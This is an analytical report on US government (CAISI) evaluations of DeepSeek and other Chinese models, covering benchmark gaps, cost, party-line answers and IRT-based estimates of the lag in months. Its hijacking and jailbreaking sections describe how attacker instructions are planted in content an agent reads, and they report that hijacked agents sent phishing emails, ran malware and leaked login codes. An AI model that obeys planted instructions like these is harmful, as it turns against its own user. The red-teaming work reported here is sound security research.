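On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Opus 4 therefore solved about 22% more tasks than V3.1, while GPT-5 solved only 15% more. On each of the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* therefore gives the range as 20% to 80%. "Over 20%" fairly describes the software result but greatly understates the cyber one. On MMLU-Pro, the gap is only 1.2 points.

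The ranking also changes with the choice of American model. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on the science benchmark and both mathematics benchmarks. It scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, and lower only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted the most capable model it could download in September 2025 would therefore have had good reason to choose DeepSeek for most kinds of work. The press release does not mention this. CAISI's headline is about the best American model on each test, which was always GPT-5 or Opus 4, and neither is available to download.

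These scores depend on the test set-up as well as the model. For tasks that take many steps, the tester has to supply the software that lets the model use tools and decide how much text the model may produce. Daily Security Review notes that developers' own scores were often higher than CAISI's, especially in software engineering, and attributes the difference to such choices and to chance. CAISI has since acknowledged that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Since the models all faced the same conditions, their ranking is probably more reliable than their exact scores. The set-up is unlikely to explain the large cyber gap, but it could explain a lead of one or two points on a knowledge test.

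### Cost

CAISI's second finding, as it said in its press release, was that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". This was surprising because DeepSeek had become famous for its low prices. CAISI based this general claim on one pair of models. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks.

CAISI was right to measure the cost of finishing a task. Developers charge by the token (a piece of text, often shorter than a word), with separate prices for those a model reads and those it writes, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes at length. CAISI explained its method more fully when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. It took the tasks that both models being compared had solved and calculated what each model's tokens would have cost at the developer's listed prices.

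The answer depends heavily on the mixture of tokens. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, lists V3.1 at $0.60 per million tokens read and $1.70 per million written. The corresponding prices for GPT-5-mini are $0.25 and $2.00, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison* (2026). Suppose that both models use the same number of tokens:

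| Task | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 100,000 tokens, write 20,000 | 9.4 cents | 6.5 cents | GPT-5-mini, by 31% |
| Read 2,000 tokens, write 20,000 | 3.5 cents | 4.1 cents | DeepSeek V3.1, by 13% |

The first task is like having an agent work through a large codebase, and the second is like writing a long answer to a short question. In practice the two models would use different numbers of tokens, so CAISI had to run them to measure how many each used. Still, an average over 13 benchmarks applies to a customer only if their work resembles the benchmarks.

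API prices don't show the cost of running the weights oneself, which depends on how busy the machines are, because the user pays for computers rather than tokens. Suppose a suitable server rents for $24 an hour. If it completes 1,000 tasks of the first kind an hour, each costs 2.4 cents, well below either API's price. If the office has only 100 such tasks an hour, each costs 24 cents, making the server by far the most expensive option. The server matches DeepSeek's API price at about 255 tasks an hour. The real numbers will vary with the hardware and software.

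The distinction is especially important for governments because an agency that has banned DeepSeek's online service can't buy tokens at DeepSeek's prices. If it may use the model at all, it has to run the weights itself or pay another company to do so, and CAISI's 35% figure covers neither of those costs. The finding also soon became outdated, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

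### Agent hijacking

Hijacking works because an AI agent reads its user's instructions and other people's text in the same way and may fail to tell them apart.

CAISI had already described how it tests whether an agent can be hijacked, using AgentDojo, a framework with four simulated environments, each with its own tools. The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages, and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI used AgentDojo's standard scenarios and attacks and wrote more of its own.

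Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the American frontier models GPT-5 and Opus 4. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI had picked R1-0528 because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the choice favored DeepSeek. In its full report, CAISI makes a weaker claim about gpt-oss, which it found to be at least as robust as every DeepSeek model.

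A buyer can't judge the size of the risk from a ratio like this. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 malicious instructions where an agent will read them. If an American model obeys one and a DeepSeek model obeys 12, switching to the American model prevents 11 hijackings. If the American model obeys 40 and the DeepSeek model obeys 480, the ratio is the same, but switching prevents 440. The ratio also doesn't show that, in the second case, the American model was still hijacked 40 times.

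The published rates look much more like the second case. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the American models. In another set of tests, according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model sent them in none, so no ratio can be calculated. For anyone considering DeepSeek for an agent that reads outside email, the 37% and 48% rates should be more alarming than the "12 times" figure.

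Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is small. If one model fails 36 of 100 tests and the other fails three, the ratio is 12. One more failure by the better model would lower the ratio to nine, and one fewer would raise it to 18, even with no change in the worse model's results.

A later contest illustrates how much the choice of comparison matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. CAISI and UK AISI helped analyse the data, which came out in 2026. Contestants succeeded at least once against every model. Their success rate against DeepSeek V3.1 was 5.4%, nearly three times the rate against GPT-5 (2.0%) and over ten times the rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).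 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than DeepSeek, at 8.5%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's, because the contestants invented their own attacks and adapted them as they went. The contest still supports CAISI's basic finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. But CAISI tested no Google model in September, and including Gemini 2.5 Pro in the frontier group might have made the ratio much smaller than 12.

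### Jailbreaking

The press release gave both rates for jailbreaking. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American reference models answered 8%. The requests covered harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. The ratio is again about 12, but the separate rates also show that the DeepSeek model had almost no resistance left. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

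The 8% figure is for one well-known technique, and an attacker with better methods could probably get the American models to comply more often.

Hijacking also threatens the agent's own user, whereas a jailbreak is carried out by the user and may harm other people. A ministry that gives a DeepSeek model to its own analysts has little reason to fear that they will ask it for malware, but a company that uses the model in a public chatbot has more. Anyone with the skill can retrain a downloaded open-weight model until it stops refusing, and this is as true of gpt-oss as of DeepSeek. Good refusals in such models therefore hinder casual users much more than skilled ones.

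### Party narratives and downloads

CAISI also asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives. DeepSeek's models gave such answers four times as often as the American models, though the rates were low. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant must come from training, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. CAISI has since enlarged the set of questions and warns that its later scores are not comparable with these.

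The adoption finding has no bearing on quality or safety. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost 11 times the earlier level. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the growth started when few people outside the field had heard of the company. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file hundreds of times and a single download can serve thousands of people.

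Usage figures are somewhat better evidence. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month.

The press release also says that DeepSeek lags behind American models in adoption, which can be true even though DeepSeek was growing quickly. Download figures in CAISI's Kimi evaluation allow a rough check of this claim. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had already had a bigger launch than R1, with at least about twice as many first-month downloads.

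### The objections

The most detailed attack on the evaluation is Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford calls the evaluation a political document presented as science. He has an obvious interest in the matter, since he develops models with few built-in refusals and offers this as a feature, while CAISI treated weak refusals as a defect. Even so, several of his points are good.

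Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with heavily protected commercial models and left out other open ones such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. CAISI did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, which resisted hijacking at least as well as DeepSeek and resisted jailbreaking much better, so openness alone doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's weakness. Hartford says that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no measurements, and CAISI's are evidence against his claim.

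One open model is still a small sample. The Gray Swan competition included SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had trained specifically to resist hijacking. Contestants succeeded against it in 5.5% of attempts, nearly the same rate as for V3.1. Amazon's Nova Premier, a commercial model, did slightly worse at 5.8%. If CAISI had tested a wider range of American models, it would probably have found that some were no safer than DeepSeek.

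Hartford also objects that outsiders can't check the private benchmarks. The usual defence is that private questions prevent developers from training on the test, deliberately or by accident. Both points are right, and the best approach is to use both kinds of benchmark and see whether the results agree. The main performance claim depends little on the private tests, because Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which show wide gaps, are public.

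He objects that CAISI gave no method for showing that DeepSeek "allegedly" charges more per token, but this misreads CAISI's claim, which was about the cost of completing tasks. A better objection is that CAISI generalised from a single pair of models.

The evaluation's timing also worked against DeepSeek. On 29 September, the day before CAISI published, the company released V3.2-Exp, an experimental successor to V3.1, and cut its API prices by more than half. LLM Stats lists a later version, V3.2-Speciale, at $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. At those prices the first task in the cost table would come to 3.6 cents, well below GPT-5-mini's 6.5, unless the newer model needs many more tokens. CAISI could hardly have tested a model that was one day old, and V3.1 had been out for only a few weeks. But price comparisons in this market can go out of date almost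 at once, and the headline used the present tense and didn't name a model.

Hartford's strongest argument is about intent. The evaluation reported no backdoor, spyware or hidden transfer of data, and he argues that officials presented ordinary engineering weaknesses as a foreign threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A high hijacking rate is not evidence that DeepSeek or Beijing wanted the model to be easy to hijack. Agents that obey planted instructions are as dangerous to DeepSeek's Chinese customers as to American ones, and anyone who can send an email can exploit them. The simplest explanation is Hartford's, that DeepSeek spent less on safety training.

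A security officer can reply that a model with weak security is a risk, whoever made it and whether or not the weakness was intended. This is a sound argument for keeping DeepSeek's 2025 models away from sensitive email. It applies equally to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova Premier, so it gives no reason to treat a model differently because it is Chinese.

Hartford is too quick to dismiss the danger to people who run the weights themselves. He invites readers to monitor their network while a local copy runs, and promises that they will see no data leave. He is right about a plain chatbot, but a hijacked agent can send data out through the network access its user gave it.

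### The November update and the later use of "12 times"

NIST's page is marked as updated on 20 November 2025, with no reason given. The trade magazine Quality Digest had reprinted the release three weeks earlier as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The reprint has the same six findings and figures, so the update did not correct any headline number. A few phrases differ. NIST's page refers to the risks of "adversaries' AI systems" where the reprint has "foreign AI systems", although an editor at the magazine may have made that change.

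Politicians and lobbyists began using the findings within days. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped the report would bring more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The strongest reason for such a bill is the flow of official data to China, and CAISI's results added no evidence of that.

Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models" are easier to subvert, and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". CAISI had tested three models from one company, which is thin evidence about Chinese models in general. The Huawei comparison also suggests that a supplier might abuse its access to a customer's network, a risk CAISI did not test.

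Axios reported the "12 times" finding accurately, specifying that it compared DeepSeek's most secure model with American frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines*, a report on the dangers of Chinese AI. Its summary omits both details, stating that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The footnote cites the September 2025 evaluation.

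CAISI's result was an average from a simulation that compared R1-0528, a model from May 2025, with GPT-5 and Opus 4. CNAS presented it as an ongoing fact about any agent that runs on any DeepSeek model. By June 2026, DeepSeek had released V4 Pro, and OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced their models several times, so the true ratio might have been higher or lower. V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 but less secure, so a later DeepSeek model isn't necessarily more secure. American models had improved, as the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 suggests.

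CNAS had no newer government figure to use. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published six weeks earlier, covered capability and cost and reported no hijacking test. CNAS itself complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. It wanted the department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, which would have given CNAS a current figure. In the same summary, CNAS argues that policymakers should judge Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities rather than by comparison with American ones. By that standard, CNAS should have quoted the 37% and 48% figures and named the models they referred to.

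## How a capability gap is turned into a number of months

CAISI's first two evaluations of Chinese models compared them with American ones test by test. The second, published on 12 December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American ones and "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, naming cyber and mathematics in particular. Those two fields had the largest gains. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, but did not improve on Cybench. It gained about seven points on each mathematics test.

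CAISI did not try to express Kimi's lag as a single number of months, which would have been hard because its results varied by subject. Kimi solved 56.2% of the software engineering tasks, well short of the 66.7% for Opus 4, a model from May 2025. On one of the mathematics tests, it beat GPT-5, which was only three months old.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by "about 8 months". It estimated a single score for each model, drew trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models, and then measured how far apart the lines were in time.

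### One score for each model

CAISI based its scores on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from only the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

It chose the simplest version, which has one parameter for each task:

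p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Fitting the equation means finding the abilities and difficulties that best match the models' answers. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields and to each benchmark within a field.

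Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker one's on every task.

CAISI published the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance.

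| Chance that V4 solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Readers can't check the factor of 12.5 by comparing two benchmark percentages, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that V4 solves 95%, 50% and 5% of the time. V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 77%. Those scores imply odds that differ by a factor of only about three, even though the odds on each task differ by a factor of 12.5.

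CAISI gave both models' scores a margin of error of 28 points either way, which is small beside a 460-point gap. That margin covers the uncertainty in estimating the scores from this set of tests, but a different set could move them by much more.

### From a score to a date

CAISI plotted each frontier model's score against its release date and fitted one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or the time since the American line reached the Chinese line's current height. As a cross-check, CAISI said V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

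Dividing a gap in points by the rate of American progress converts it to months. OpenAI and DeepSeek released GPT-5.5 and V4 in the same week, so the 460-point gap between the models is close to the vertical distance between the American and Chinese trend lines. A lag of eight months then implies that the American frontier was rising by about 57 points a month. The faster that frontier rises, the fewer months a given gap represents. At 46 points a month, the same two models would have been ten months apart, and at 77 points a month, they would have been six months apart.

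The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking lag, which CAISI measured, from a forward-looking one, the time the trailing side will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking lag can be roughly estimated from *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes on CAISI's chart, which puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025. V4 reached 800 about 15 months later, a gain of about 43 points a month. At that pace, a Chinese model would need almost 11 months to match GPT-5.5.

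By this arithmetic, the American line is somewhat steeper. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the chart that way and reported that Chinese models were falling further behind. But CAISI wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lead, and the two slopes are similar according to the personal notes. The notes list eight models on the Chinese line, too few to establish whether the gap was growing.

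### What the single score hides

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in CAISI's tests, with the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 in percentage points.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
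| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |

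V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of three mathematics tests and was within three points on the other two. It beat Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model less than three months old, on all three and on FrontierScience. It was far behind both models in cyber and abstract reasoning.

A plain average of the five fields gives GPT-5.5 83% and V4 63%. This is simpler than CAISI's method but uses the same weighting. CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench account for 89% of the 20-point gap. The first two count for a lot because each is the only benchmark in its field. If all nine benchmarks had equal weight, the gap would shrink to about 14 points. Neither weighting is wrong, but either average is of little use to a company that wants a model for scientific questions.

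The one-parameter formula assumes that each model has a single ability, so a model that is behind should be behind by the same factor everywhere. V4's results don't fit that assumption well, partly because the mathematics tests were too easy. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that scored 749 overall, got at least 90% on each of them, which leaves little room for a better model to pull ahead. DeepSeek reported that V4 scored 38% on Apex, a much harder mathematics benchmark, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The parity in mathematics in CAISI's table is therefore partly due to the easy tests, although V4 also beat Opus 4.6 on Apex.

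The gap is widest in cyber, but the cyber score also has the weakest support. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted IRT model to estimate its results on the rest.

The comparison with GPT-5 is odd in a similar way. CAISI kept four benchmarks from its Kimi evaluation, in which it had also tested GPT-5, and V4 did better than GPT-5 on all four:

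| Benchmark | GPT-5, in the Kimi evaluation | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63 | 74 |
| GPQA | 87 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two evaluations, so the comparison is imperfect. If it roughly holds, V4 must have done worse than GPT-5 on other benchmarks, probably including some of the newer ones, since the two are equal overall. The eight-month estimate depends heavily on tests CAISI added since December.

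There was a good reason to add them. Once most models score above 90%, a test can no longer rank them.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

CAISI wrote that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. But on CAISI's own tests, V4 was about as capable as a model eight months old.

The "two months" is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark scores. DeepSeek's own estimate was longer. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), said that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". It also said that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was five months old, on work as an agent. DeepSeek therefore put the lag at three to six months and CAISI put it at eight, a much smaller disagreement than two months against eight. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in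 *DeepSeek V4*, quoted the company's estimate and added that the gap "feels further".

The scores in DeepSeek's report don't show a clear tie with Opus 4.6 either. Of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both models, V4 scored higher on eight and lower on 13, often by a point or two.

DeepSeek and CAISI both ran SWE-bench Verified, so comparing their scores shows how much the set-up matters. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. CAISI's score was almost seven points lower for V4 but less than two points lower for Opus 4.6. CAISI's 74% is also about what DeepSeek measured with V4's reasoning mode switched off.

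DeepSeek used its own testing software and let the model take up to 500 steps, with as many as 512,000 tokens in view at once. CAISI used a standard agent program and stopped each attempt after 500,000 "weighted" tokens (one million on PortBench and the hacking challenges). CAISI named token budgets, instructions and agent software as likely reasons for its low scores on this benchmark. A fixed budget is fair in that every model gets the same one and users do pay for tokens, but it hurts a model that reaches the right answer only after using many tokens. A developer will also naturally tune a model to work well in its own software.

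The DeepSeek score that CAISI managed to reproduce was on GPQA, which needs no agent software.

### The objection to CAISI's choice of tests

The eight-month figure may be biased toward American models. CAISI, the American agency that produced it, developed two of the three benchmarks that account for most of the gap, and outsiders can't run PortBench. A Chinese government laboratory using its own private tests might well get a different result.

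CAISI answered that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This guards against the simplest way of rigging a comparison, which is to run 30 tests and publish only the ten worst results. It does not show that the set is a balanced sample of what people want from AI, since an evaluator can also choose an unbalanced set in advance.

The safeguard also doesn't cover CAISI's chart comparing the two sets of results. The chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose beside only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 "lags behind U.S. models", so both sets are selected by result. The eight-month estimate, however, comes from the full suite.

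Private tests keep developers from training on the questions. CAISI described PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held out and uncontaminated, and DeepSeek's V4 did much worse on both than its public scores would suggest. The lower scores could mean that DeepSeek tuned V4 for well-known benchmarks or that V4 is weaker at unfamiliar problems, but the distinction matters little to a buyer.

Contamination explains the results on the hacking challenges less well. CAISI drew the challenges from a platform that Arizona State University runs for students and hobbyists, yet V4 still did badly on them.

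Outside evidence supports CAISI on abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be new to the model. CAISI had no part in choosing the puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which owns them, tests models itself. ARC Prize's *Results* give Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026, 60.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, 89.2%. This 28.8-point gap is about as wide as the one CAISI found between V4 and GPT-5.5.

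### Which models and which dates

CAISI compared publicly released models by their release dates, but developers differ in how long they wait to release a finished model. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April, and then only for a limited group of users. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, release dates understate the American lead. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could add about a month. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold their models back, so this estimate relies on a guess about the Chinese delay.

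Adding a model such as Mythos Preview to the frontier would not change the result of a method that matches V4 to the American model closest in ability, because V4 is far less capable than Mythos Preview. But the addition would make a fitted line steeper. In scaling01's calculations, Anthropic's models improve by 25 points a year on one widely used index with Mythos Preview included and by 18 without it.

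The comparison also requires choosing a Chinese model. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released a few days before V4, scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, lists Kimi K2.6 at 54 points, V4 at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60.

The same models and scores can give different lags, depending on how the lag is measured. The research group Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), just above GPT-5 at 150.0 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Kimi came out eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, and either figure is a defensible estimate of the lag. scaling01 recommends reporting both figures along with an estimate from fitted lines, but warns that a straight line will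 hide any sudden break in the trend.

The uncertainty in the scores is even larger. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's. Most of the models' intervals extend upwards by a similar amount, which suggests that they share much of the error and that the ranking is more certain than the intervals imply. Even so, the data are far too imprecise to support a lag quoted to a tenth of a month.

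### Cost

CAISI's other main finding was that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model it found that was not much worse than V4 on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token.

This reversed NIST's September 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek lagged on cost, among other areas. Both models compared and their prices had changed since then. CAISI also stated the new result more carefully, giving the number of benchmarks and the range, while the earlier press release gave only an average.

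DeepSeek's price list explains why the result varies so much from one benchmark to another.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text it has already read (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

An agent usually rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and DeepSeek charges very little for this cached text. If an agent read a million tokens, 95% of them cached, and wrote 20,000, V4 would cost 17 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 20 cents. If only half the tokens it read were cached, V4 would cost 95 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 50 cents. A customer who rents V4 from another host may not get the discount.

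The comparison left out PortBench because its scoring didn't suit the method, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical problem with the GPT-5.4 mini run. CAISI headed this part of its report with the claim that V4 "costs less than other models of similar capability", based on a comparison with a single American model. In 2025 it had also generalised from a single pair of models, but reached the opposite conclusion.

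### Independent estimates up to December 2026

CAISI's number was similar to earlier estimates. Epoch AI had found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. A week before CAISI published, two fellows in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) judged V4 consistent with an American lead of about seven months. One of them, Chris McGuire, thought the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own development. However, Epoch AI's average covers three years in which the gap varied a great deal, so it is weak evidence of the gap in April 2026.

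Most estimates for the spring of 2026 were shorter. On 29 May Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons were nearly equivalent at the time. Kimi K2.6 was open-weight and scored higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker based on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, matched V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and put it 2.2 months behind.

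The same model was therefore two months behind by one measure and eight by another. The statistical method explains little of this difference. Like CAISI's method, Epoch's index uses item response theory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach behind the index. Epoch's version works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it adds a slope for each benchmark because some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. This refinement of CAISI's approach is unlikely to halve the lag by itself. The larger difference is in the tests. Agent work and short coding problems, on which Chinese developers have concentrated, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, according to scaling01's calculation. CAISI gave 40% of its weight to cyber and abstract reasoning.

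Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the company's own 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model one week older, on 19. The benchmarks included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. On Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind American models. On a preliminary ECI score, the estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 using fitted lines. If the trends hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis' index in late 2027 but never on ECI.

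The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a more concrete measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so they needed 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months, to build that lead. CAISI used its trend lines to convert a ratio into months in the same way.

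Narrower tests still show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a visual reasoning test from September, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

The most recent overall estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, he looked back from the day the developer published the weights to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or better score. His scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, another IRT estimate, according to the firm's Chinese-language comparison page, *开放权重模型比较*.

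On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag had been 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, even if the models don't change, so an estimate made on launch day gives a smaller lag than one made a month later. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

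His figures also let readers consider a model's country of origin separately from whether its weights are open. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi.

| Source | Model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's own tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | IRT over five fields | About 8 |
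| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend lines |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
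| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on 3 December |

On general indices, the best Chinese models of late 2026 are probably two to five months behind the best American models on sale. CAISI's figure of eight months was a fair result for the model it evaluated in April 2026 on its own set of tests, but it was out of date by December because Chinese developers had replaced that model several times.

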